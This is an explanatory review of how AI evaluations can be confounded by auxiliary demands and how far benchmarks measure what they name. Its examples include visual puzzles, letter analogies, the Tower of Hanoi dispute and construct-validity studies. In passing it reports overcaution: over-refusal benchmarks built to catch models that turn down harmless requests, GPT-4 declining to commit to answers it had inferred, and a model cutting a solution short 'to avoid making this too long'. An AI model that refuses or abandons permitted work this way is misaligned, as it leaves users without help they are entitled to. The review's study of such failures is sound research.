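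Having to answer in words may itself make a visual test harder. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 visual questions that require little language, such as following a line through a tangle or counting blocks in a stack. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, answered 49.7% correctly, compared with 94.1% for adults. On mazes, it scored 30% and adults scored 95%.

One suspected cause is that models turn pictures into words too early and lose detail. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had to follow three tangled lines from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. It described a line's path in words, switched to another line where they crossed, and ended at the wrong bin. A person would follow the line with a finger. The written reasoning shows where the model went wrong, but not why. The model might have lost the line because it was using words, or because it could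 not see the crossing clearly.

The researchers therefore adapted 280 of the questions for image generators, which answered by drawing on the picture, for example by tracing a route through a maze or circling the odd one out. The best of the three generators, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, and none of them solved any of the mazes. The automatic judge agreed with human judges on 96% of Nano Banana Pro's drawings, so scoring errors explain little of its low score.

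These results don't rule out that having to use words was sometimes the obstacle. The generators were different systems from the models that answered in words, and the researchers say that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Nano Banana Pro scored 6.7% in visual tracking, the category that includes mazes, which was its lowest result in any category. The figures therefore don't support the researchers' claim that drawing brought promising gains, especially in visual tracking.

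Drawing also replaces one auxiliary demand with another. To solve a maze by drawing, a generator has to leave the walls unchanged and place a thin line accurately between them. It might find the route and still fail to draw it. A good control would be a maze with the correct route already faintly marked for the generator to trace. If it cannot do that, its score on ordinary mazes does not show whether it can find the route. A fairer comparison between written and drawn answers would also use one model that can produce both.

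### Why a long episode need not test memory

Searching a building can take hundreds of steps, so the task might test memory. Wang and colleagues checked how much memory their agent needed by changing what the model that chooses the route could see of the agent's earlier exploration. The rest of the system stayed the same and kept its own map.

| What the model sees of its earlier exploration | Episodes passed |
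|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.9% |
| Written notes on the last ten places visited | 73.6% |
| Marks beside places already visited | 76.5% |
| Colours on each possible route, showing whether anything beyond it is unexplored | 81.2% |

The model's choices led to success in 71.9% of episodes even when it had no record of where it had been. In many buildings, an agent can succeed by looking at the current view and picking the most promising door. A task requires memory only if the agent needs information that it can no longer see, work out or look up.

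The format of the record also matters. The written notes helped so little that the difference could easily be chance, while the coloured routes added about nine percentage points. An evaluator who had tried only the notes might have concluded that the agent did not need a record of the past, or that the model could not use one. However, the colours also showed where unexplored space remained, which the notes did not, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the format alone.

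Long episodes can also produce failures that look like forgetting. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each decision, regardless of what happened earlier. It will complete about 82% of episodes with 20 decisions, but only about 37% of those with 100 (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Its success rate falls as episodes get longer, even though memory plays no part.

On GOAT-Bench, GPT-6 Astra with its guide passed 99.3% of individual searches, and each series contained an average of 7.4 searches. If failures were independent, it should have completed about 95% of the series, and it completed 94%. The lower score for whole series is therefore not evidence that the agent had trouble remembering earlier searches.

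A better test of memory varies the delay, as Diamond and Goldman-Rakic did with infants, while keeping the number of decisions the same, so that longer delays don't also bring more chances to make a mistake. What the agent can look up also matters. In the Animal-AI study, Mecattaf and colleagues gave the models every earlier image and script from the same episode with each new request. A model that had seen where a reward disappeared could go back to that image, while a child had to remember the location.

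## Which demands may fairly be removed from a language model's test?

Written tests have auxiliary demands too. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested the same knowledge in a more demanding and a less demanding way. To find out whether a model can recognise a grammatical sentence, for example, they used pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the more demanding format, the model read both sentences and had to answer 1 or 2 to say which was more grammatical. In the less demanding format, the model answered no question and passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence.

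Hu and Frank tested 13 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, in four domains. Models generally did better in the less demanding format, and the gap between formats was significantly larger for smaller models in three of the domains.

| Domain | More demanding | Less demanding | Does the gap shrink as models grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Say which sentence is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |
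| Predicting a word | Answer a question about which word comes next | Measure the word's probability in the text itself | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Number patterns | Write the answer | Choose from a list | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Trick questions | Write the answer | Choose between the correct and the tempting answer | Not significantly |

Two of the model families, Pythia and OLMo, scored close to chance level (50%) when asked which sentence was better. An evaluator who had only asked the question would have concluded that they could not recognise grammatical sentences, although the probabilities they assigned to the sentences showed that they often could.

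The grammar comparison is fair because guessing scores 50% in both formats. With number patterns and trick questions, a model that understands nothing will sometimes pick the right option by luck but will almost never write the right answer that way. Small models could therefore show a large gap between the formats without having any hidden ability.

Offering only two options for the trick questions removed the demand of writing an answer, but it also gave small models credit they had not earned. In one question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting price for the coat is $3, and the correct one is $1.50. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers. Small models slightly preferred the correct ones, but when they could write anything, they mostly gave answers that were neither. They probably avoided the tempting answers because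 they had not understood the questions well enough to be misled.

### Counting letters in a shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees that *a b c d* becomes *a b c e* and has to change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most problems of this kind. But the alphabet appeared very often in the model's training data, and the model might have relied on that.

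Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, printed a fictional alphabet above each analogy problem, with up to 20 letters rearranged or symbols in place of the letters. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 averaged 49% and GPT-4 averaged 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did much worse with the unfamiliar ones.

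The models might have been unable to use the new order, so Lewis and Mitchell also asked them which letter came before or after a given one. When letters were out of their usual places, GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous letter 97% of the time. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models often lack the robust, general reasoning that people show on these problems.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to an earlier version of this study and a similar one by Hodel and West in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that the real obstacle was counting, because solving a problem with a shuffled alphabet requires converting letters into positions, and language models were known to count badly. They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code.

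In the shuffled alphabet, the sixth to tenth letters are *b f z t n* and the 21st to 25th are *p d i c s*. Suppose *b f z t* becomes *b f z n*, and the solver has to change *p d i c* in the same way. A short program can convert the first change into 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10, and *p d i c* into 21 22 23 24. The last number goes up by one, so 24 becomes 25 and the answer is *p d i s*.

With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people. It solved 40 of 60 problems based on neighbouring letters and 30 of 60 in which the rule moved two places at a time. Without code, it did significantly worse than people.

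However, the two conditions differed in more than code. Without code, GPT-4 was told to give only the answer, whereas with code it could reason in writing first and usually did. A third condition, with written reasoning but no code, would have shown which of the two helped. The ten problems where GPT-4 had to extend a sequence in steps of two hint that code mattered. It used code to measure the step in only one of them, and that was the only one it answered correctly.

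In their rejoinder, Lewis and Mitchell deny that the problems require counting. A solver needs to know only which letter comes after which, not that *p* is the 21st letter in a changed alphabet. Those alphabets were meant to test the abstract idea of succession. Code also replaces an unfamiliar order with the familiar 1, 2, 3. GPT-4 with code was still weak on problems where numbers helped less. It solved none of the 20 problems that involved repairing a faulty sequence and six of the 20 that involved sorting one.

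Those last scores are probably too low. If *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*, the intended rule is to sort the letters into alphabetical order, but "swap the second and fourth letters" fits just as well. Webb and colleagues found that 16 of GPT-4's 20 wrong repairs followed a valid alternative rule like this. Guessing which rule the designers intended is another auxiliary demand, though people face it too.

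Counting can't easily explain why GPT-4 did badly on problems with neighbouring letters, because they require a solver to look up the next letter but not to count. Look-up errors can't easily explain it either. A four-letter problem needs about eight look-ups, and if each is right 97% of the time, all eight will be right 78% of the time, well above GPT-4's average of 45%. But Lewis and Mitchell tested look-ups one at a time, whereas GPT-4 had to do all the look-ups in an analogy without writing anything down. That could have been the main obstacle, and if so, the low scores are weak evidence about its ability to count or to draw analogies.

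Newer models have largely overcome the difficulty, whatever its cause. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 problems each from the benchmark that Webb and colleagues had used. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, solved 99% of the problems with neighbouring letters and 97% of the problems with steps of two, on which people had averaged 51.5%. The weakest of the five, GLM-5.3, solved 59% and 30% respectively.

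GPT-4's failure was therefore not a permanent limit of language models. But the new scores don't show why it failed, because Long and colleagues don't state whether the models could run code. The problems had also been public for more than two years, so some models may have been trained on them. GPT-5.4's score on neighbouring letters fell from 99% to 89% when it was set to reason less before answering, which fits the idea that GPT-4 lacked room to work through the problems.

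### Writing out a thousand moves

The second dispute is about reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested them on puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

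The models had to list every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached this point, their working also became shorter, although they had plenty of room to write more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills.

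Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blames the test. One of his objections is that the longest puzzles required more text than Claude could write. Each move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and Claude's limit was 64,000. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before this limit, since eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens. He suggests that they chose to stop early, and cites a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

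Another objection, an indisputable one, was that Shojaee and colleagues had included puzzles with no solution and counted every attempt at them as a failure. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross in a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. They nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

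In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river crossings and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the models still failed. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40, and with ten disks it usually came within the first 100. If a model had only stopped early, its list of moves would have been short but correct. Most models also began to fail at river crossings with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

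*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the river-crossing experiment using only solvable puzzles and reported that models could handle more than 100 pairs, but it still found failures on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. Its river-crossing results conflict less with the original ones than they seem to, because three pairs with a boat for two are much trickier than 100 pairs with a larger boat. A puzzle with more than five pairs is solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, and a boat that size makes it easy, since one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time.

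### Slips or a lack of reasoning?

Slips can add up over a long list of moves and look like a sudden collapse. The table assumes a model that has the correct procedure but gets one move in 200 wrong at random.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of getting every move right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It keeps the puzzle at ten disks and asks the language model for either the first few moves or a longer series, so only the length of the answer changes. Accuracy still collapsed on long answers, and the pattern fitted a model in which small random errors add up.

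A constant rate of slips can't explain all of the Apple results, though. If the first error typically comes within 100 moves, the model must get about one move in 100 wrong, or more. At that rate it would solve only 73% of five-disk puzzles, which Claude solved almost every time. Slips therefore seem to become more frequent as disks are added, perhaps because the positions are harder to keep track of. Random slips could explain failures on an 11-move river crossing only if they were far more common there.

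As a control, Shojaee and colleagues included the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the instructions, so that the models only had to follow it. The models did no better. The researchers saw this as a further weakness, and it is, but it also suggests that finding the method was not what had stopped the models. Their failures on the puzzle are therefore weak evidence that they could not work out how to solve it.

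*LEAD* (2026) can locate such errors more precisely because it gives the model the best strategy and has it write down each move and the resulting position. An evaluator can then see whether the model chose a wrong move or chose correctly but lost track of the disks.

Models newer than the ones Apple tested still have difficulty with long solutions. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and models including GPT-5 Pro. It describes a sharp collapse once a solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of. These studies can't show how many disks the stronger models released since then could manage.

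### Reluctance to commit to an answer

A model can also fail because it is too cautious. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues used stories in which someone commits a faux pas, an unintentionally hurtful remark. In one, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa says they are horrible and that she hopes Jill will replace them. The final question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 did worse than people on this test, mainly because it tended to reply that the story did not give enough information to be sure.

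That is strictly true, so the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know, and GPT-4 then answered correctly every time. It had made the inference but had not stated it as fact.

The new question made the test easier to pass by luck, because it offered only two answers and "did not know" was always correct. Another model, LLaMA2-70B, had done better than people on the original test, but it might have been giving that answer regardless of the story. So Strachan and colleagues wrote versions of the stories in which the speaker probably did know, or in which nothing suggested either answer. GPT-4's answers changed with the story, but LLaMA2-70B was biased towards "did not know", so its high score had been misleading.

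### When is a demand really auxiliary?

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf define an auxiliary demand as something that worsens performance but is conceptually independent of the capability under test. Having to explain which sentence is grammatical meets both conditions, since young children speak grammatically long before they can discuss grammar. Millière and Rathkopf argue that evaluators who ignore such demands are biased against models, because a task that is trivial for a person may not be trivial for a machine.

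An early study found that people were better than language models at handling sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf also count a lack of space to work through a problem as an auxiliary factor. A student who can't solve a problem mentally may solve it with pen and paper, and a model that fails when it has to answer immediately may succeed when it can write out its reasoning. On this view, it was unfair to give GPT-4 analogy problems that allowed only an answer. The two also think counting was an unfair obstacle, because although people also have to keep track of how far to move along the alphabet, they can keep looking back at it.

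One objection is that this reasoning could excuse any failure. Someone defending a model could call counting an auxiliary demand when the model can't count, and say the same of keeping its place when it gets lost after 100 moves. Shojaee and colleagues compare allowing tools to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student can work it out. Following a long procedure without mistakes is arguably a large part of what people mean by careful reasoning.

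An excuse is at least testable, because it predicts that the model will succeed once the demand is gone. Webb and colleagues made such a prediction and checked it. The idea that models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because they could not find the method predicted that giving them the method would help, and it didn't. But success after a change is not enough either, since the change may have made the test passable without the target capability. A fair change should meet four criteria:

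1. The demand lies outside the definition of the target, which the evaluator wrote down before seeing the results.
2. Removing the demand does not supply the answer.
3. People and models get the same relief, if the test compares them.
4. A system known to lack the target capability still fails afterwards.

The table applies them to four of the changes.

| Change | Outside the target? | Answer still withheld? | Same relief for people? | Would a system without the capability fail? |
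|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare probabilities instead of asking about grammar | Yes | Yes | No people took part | Probably |
| Let GPT-4 run code on letter strings | Disputed | Partly | No | Not on every problem |
| Accept a program for the Tower of Hanoi | Depends on the target | No, if the model has memorised it | No people took part | No |
| Ask which is more likely in the faux pas test | Yes | Yes | Possible | Only with the extra stories |

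The grammar test does best. To check the fourth criterion, one could run it on a model trained on text with the words in each sentence shuffled. That model should score about 50%. A much higher score would mean that the answers can be predicted from something other than grammar, such as how common the words are.

Letting a model run code works less well for letter-string analogies, because a very simple program can solve some of them. Once the letters are converted to numbers, the program can subtract the first string from the second and add the difference to the third. This would solve every problem in which one letter at the beginning or end moves along the alphabet, though hardly anyone would say that the program could reason by analogy in general. It would fail many of the sorting and repair problems, because the out-of-place letter may be in a different position in the new string. Those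 problems are therefore more informative when the model can run code.

Converting letters into numbers can still be a legitimate method. Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a method just because people don't use it, and this one would work with any alphabet, including one made of symbols. A fairer test would give people and models each letter's position, printed beside it, and let both make notes. If a model then did as well as people on all six types of problem, difficulty with counting would convincingly explain its earlier failures. If it improved only on the problems that the subtraction program can solve, Lewis and Mitchell's doubts would remain.

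Lawsen's request for a program fails the fourth criterion most clearly. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could recall the solution without understanding it. A puzzle with an unfamiliar extra rule, such as forbidding direct moves between two pegs, would better test whether a model can work out a method. The evaluator could still accept a program as the answer, but would have to check that the textbook program fails on the modified puzzle.

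The criteria also don't settle whether following a long procedure is part of reasoning, because that depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Listing 1,023 moves is an auxiliary demand if the evaluator is testing whether a model can find a method. But an evaluator testing whether it can carry out a long procedure without help needs the full list, since accepting a program that generates the moves would remove the ability being tested. The word "reasoning" covers both abilities, which is partly why the two sides of the Apple dispute could disagree about the same failures.

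An evaluator can avoid the argument by measuring a model's ability to apply the rule separately from its ability to keep applying it. *LEAD* includes a condition in which the model sees only the current position of the disks and has to give one move and the position that follows. A model that makes almost no mistakes this way, but fails when it has to produce the whole solution at once, can apply the rule but has trouble sustaining it. That weakness may not matter to someone who plans to use the model with software that stores the position after every step, but it does matter to someone who wants the model to work through a long calculation unaided.

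## Do published benchmarks isolate the capabilities they name?

A benchmark with "reasoning" in its name might test whether a model can find a method, whether it can follow one for a thousand steps, or mostly whether it knows chemistry. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures its construct, the capability or other property its designers say it measures.

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two ways to check construct validity with correlations. People who do well on one test of a construct should also do well on other tests of it (convergent validity), and scores should correlate less between tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). For example, two reasoning benchmarks should rank language models in a similar order, and a benchmark of factual knowledge should rank them in a somewhat different one.

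Two tests can also agree because they share a confound, such as ramps that some agents can't climb. In Campbell and Fiske's design, researchers therefore measure several constructs, each with the same set of methods, to see whether scores agree because of the construct or the method.

### When strong models are good at everything

Discriminant validity is hard to establish for language models because their scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard, on subjects as different as scientific knowledge and paid professional work. Scores on every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156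 models on ten benchmarks.

The correlations between these benchmarks could come from a single capability that they all measure or from a shared trend across models. Suppose each score is the sum of a general trend, which is higher for newer and larger models, and a separate skill that only one benchmark tests. If the variance of the trend is four times that of each skill, two benchmarks that test unrelated skills will correlate at 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. They wouldn't correlate among models at the same point on the trend.

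There is good evidence for such a trend. Zhu found that release date alone could account for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. On a different leaderboard, Kearns (2026) found in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor seemed to be a proxy for model size. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, so mixing them inflates the correlations.

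Comparing only models of about the same age helps, but it leaves few models to compare. In Krakauer's data, the average correlation among four benchmarks was 0.90 for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 0.43 for models from September 2024 onwards, but the later group contained only four models. Saturation is another problem, because once nearly every model scores above 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are too small to correlate with scores on other benchmarks.

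A high correlation between a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark is therefore weak evidence that they measure the same thing. Correlations also can't reveal a demand that every model in the sample meets. If all the models read English well, their scores won't show that a reasoning benchmark also requires reading, though a weaker model could fail because it reads poorly.

As another check, Zhu predicted scores on each of four "economic" benchmarks, meant to resemble paid work, from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation and three separate factors explained 81%, so one general score leaves something out. But the three factors also improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks, and the advantage reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees. These results give little reason to think that the economic benchmarks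 measure a capability of their own.

### What 445 benchmark papers report

Another way to judge a benchmark is to read how its designers justify it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a suitable language model benchmark.

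About 22% of the papers did not define what their benchmark was supposed to measure, and the reviewers judged nearly half of the definitions in the other 78% to be contested. That leaves about 41% of the papers with a definition that most researchers would accept (0.782 × 0.522 ≈ 0.41). Without such a definition, researchers cannot tell which of a benchmark's demands are auxiliary.

Designers also described the target of 61% of the benchmarks as a combination of abilities. "Agentic capabilities", for example, might include working out what a user wants and producing output in the right structure. About 21% of the benchmarks required a particular output format, such as JSON, which can itself be difficult for a model. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

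Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring the abilities that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to test. If world knowledge is one of them, evaluators should first test that knowledge and then adjust the scores. They should also test formatting separately, and let models try again when only the format was wrong. If a second model extracts the answers from the responses, evaluators should check its accuracy.

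Bean and colleagues apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that its designers also describe as a probe of reasoning. The problems require reading, logic and arithmetic. The designers gave their own model a calculator, but other evaluators might not. Bean and colleagues suggest that models answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, and that the scoring software calculate the result. A model that understood the problem but would have made an arithmetic mistake could then pass.

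Adjusting scores for missing knowledge is difficult. Suppose a model answers 45% of the questions correctly and knows the necessary facts for 60%. If it never answers correctly without the facts, it correctly answers 45 / 60 = 75% of the questions whose facts it knows. But those may also be the easier questions, so 75% could overstate its reasoning ability. Supplying the facts with every question would avoid this problem.

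The percentages in the review are approximate. Two people reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies publish themselves.

### Ranking 53 models on 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran the correlational checks on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what the designers said they measured, ran 53 models on them, and compared the resulting rankings.

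Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks that were saturated and four whose rankings seemed to depend on the answer format. The scoring software for the last four accepted only exact matches, and the resulting ranking of three models differed from the ranking in an earlier project called HELM. HELM had given the models sample answers, but Desai and colleagues had not. Three models is a very small sample, but the difference suggests that these benchmarks partly tested whether a model could guess the expected format.

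Among the remaining capability benchmarks, model rankings on reasoning tests agreed with those on knowledge tests about as well as with each other. Only summarisation produced distinct rankings. Among the safety benchmarks, two tests of bias, or two of whether a model refuses harmful requests, often produced unrelated or even opposite rankings. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though negatively for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

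One pair of benchmark types, refusal and over-refusal, clearly did measure different things. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on an ordinary refusal benchmark, so researchers designed over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that turn down harmless requests. Models that scored higher on refusal tended to score lower on over-refusal.

The scoring method also mattered. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared score format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). For example, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of with the refusal benchmarks on which a language model judged free responses. Campbell and Fiske's design was meant to expose this kind of method effect.

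Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question is unanswerable. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also have failed to notice that the passage doesn't contain the answer. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. The direction of the errors would help separate the two explanations, since an unbiased model that reasons badly should choose Maria about as often as John. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more often report accuracy.

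Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. Their open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so general ability probably had a strong effect on scores across benchmarks. This could explain why reasoning and knowledge were indistinguishable, and BBQ might correlate with reasoning benchmarks only because both depend on general ability. Even then, BBQ accuracy would not measure bias alone. General ability can't easily explain why safety benchmarks disagree, but researchers may have grouped several kinds of harm under one name, in which case the benchmarks could still be sound.

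### Rating the demands of each question

An evaluator can examine what each question requires instead of comparing models. Zhou and colleagues do this with ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". They wrote rubrics for scoring each question on 18 demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are kinds of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Ten simple sums, for example, take longer than one but require no better understanding of arithmetic. The researchers also record, as a separate number, how hard the answer is to guess.

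In a March 2025 preprint, GPT-4o used a set of rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and resolved their disagreements, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with the agreed ratings (0.86 on average).

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. They defined a model's ability as the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. On the questions that qualified for natural science, Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% correctly, and its ability was 4.3. If someone added 500 copies of the hardest questions, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. Like a measurement layout, this method doesn't need other models' results.

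To test whether the ratings could predict success, the researchers trained a simple predictor on them for each model. They compared it with a language model they had trained to predict success from the question's text. The table shows the probability that a predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

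| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Question text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings were most useful on unfamiliar material, where evaluators most need predictions, but they helped less with reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

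*Nature* published a later version of the preprint in 2026. Microsoft Research's post about that version, *ADeLe*, reports an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The preprint also reports 0.88 for GPT-4o, but that figure is for new questions from familiar tasks, and it uses the measure in the table, not the percentage of correct predictions. The preprint's figure for new benchmarks is 0.83.

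The ratings also showed that some benchmarks measure more than their designers say. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to test logical reasoning, but its questions also require considerable use of most of the other abilities. The reasoning part of LiveBench has a similar problem. Three others, TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, are meant to test reasoning about time, but their questions cover too narrow a range of difficulty to show how far a model's ability goes.

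Whether an extra demand confounds a result depends on the model's ability to meet it. If a logic question needs everyday knowledge at level 2, a model with a knowledge ability of 5 will rarely fail for lack of knowledge, but a model with an ability of 1.5 often will. The same benchmark can therefore be a fair test of logic for the first model and a test of knowledge for the second.

### Can ratings supply missing contrasts?

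A serious objection to ADeLe is that rating existing questions can't create contrasts that the questions lack, such as hard logic combined with easy science. Zhou and colleagues report that very few of their questions involve only one demand, and two of the correlations between demands exceed 0.8. Prunty and colleagues had the same problem when they rated existing items for their workplace profiles.

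The rule for choosing questions only partly solves this. It leaves out a question if another demand is higher than the one being measured, but keeps it if the two are equal. A question at level 4 for both logic and natural science can therefore count towards both abilities, and a model that fails it only because it lacks logic ability will also seem worse at science.

As with measurement layouts, good predictions don't show that a profile is right. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their measures predicted success about as well as the full set.

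Even when two demands have a correlation of 0.8, some questions are high on one and low on the other, and ADeLe's pool of 16,000 questions makes them easier to find. Designers can also use the ratings to see where new questions are needed. For example, only about 300 questions in the battery tested understanding of other minds. Zhou and colleagues call for benchmarks with "purer" items. A designer could take a question that requires both logic and science and write a second version that supplies the scientific facts. This would create the missing contrast, but it would require running the models on the new version.

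### What others need to check a benchmark

Ratings cover only the demands that the rubric writers anticipated. To find other confounds, researchers need to see which questions each model got right. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish every item, the exact test conditions, each model's response and its score. The researchers behind the proposal have built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items.

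They used it to examine a deduction task from the bAbI benchmark. A typical item states what various animals fear and which animal Emily is, then asks what Emily is afraid of. They grouped the items by which models passed and failed them. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models apparently differed partly in which animals they tended to name. A model with a habit of answering "wolf" could pass hundreds of items without any deduction, and nobody could tell this from its overall score.

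One objection to publishing items is that developers can then more easily train models on them, deliberately or not. The proposal lets designers keep some items secret, restrict access or delay the release. Designers could also publish demand ratings and results without the text of the items. Other researchers could then check whether two demands always rise together, but they could not have found the problem with bAbI from this data, because it was visible only in the answers.

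Another objection is the extra work. The responses already exist once someone has run the benchmark, so most of the effort goes into converting and checking the files. Control tasks take more work, because designers have to write them and run every model on them, but they can settle questions that the other data leave open. Suppose a logic benchmark has 200 questions, half about a short passage and half about a long document.

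| What the designers release | What others can learn about one model |
|---|---|
| The overall score | It passed 60% |
| Results for each item, with demand ratings | It passed 80% of the questions on short passages and 40% of those on long documents |
| Controls that replace each long document with its relevant paragraph | It passed 78% of the questions on long documents when it saw only that paragraph |

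The results for each item suggest that long documents cause failures, but the questions about long documents might also require harder logic. The controls shorten the documents and keep the logic the same, so the rise in accuracy from 40% to 78% means that the model mostly had trouble with document length. Someone who saw only the overall score might have blamed poor logic for all 80 failures, although 38 of them disappear when the documents are shorter.
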